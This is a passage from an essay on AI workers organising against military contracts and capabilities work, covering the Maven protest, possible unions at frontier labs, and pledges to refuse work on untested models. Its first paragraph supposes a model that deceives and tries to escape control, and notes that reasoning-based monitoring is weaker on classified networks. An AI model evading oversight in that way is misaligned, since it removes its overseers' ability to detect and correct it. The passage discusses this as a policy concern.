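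The two objections overlap on one point. Turner points out that a company's safety staff often look for signs of deception by reading a model's written reasoning. They can't do this on a classified network that is cut off from the company, and the military may have nobody trained to do it. A model trying to escape control would then have less supervision in a place where it could do more damage. Someone who worries about extinction therefore has a reason to support limits on military use, even if they don't object to armies.

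The methods of the Maven protest are much harder to use against capabilities work. Google could leave Maven and keep almost all of its business, but a frontier AI company that stopped improving its models would give up its main product. Employees would therefore need far more support, and they would need it at several companies, since a strike at one would help its rivals. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that this might start a union movement there. The same employee said that some Anthropic staff are already interested in organising.

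Such a movement would do better to ask for something a company could grant without closing down, such as outside testing before each large training run. It could also ask researchers at several companies to pledge that they would refuse to work on an untested model once enough of their counterparts at rival companies had promised the same. Ruth could sign the pledge before deciding whether to take the job.
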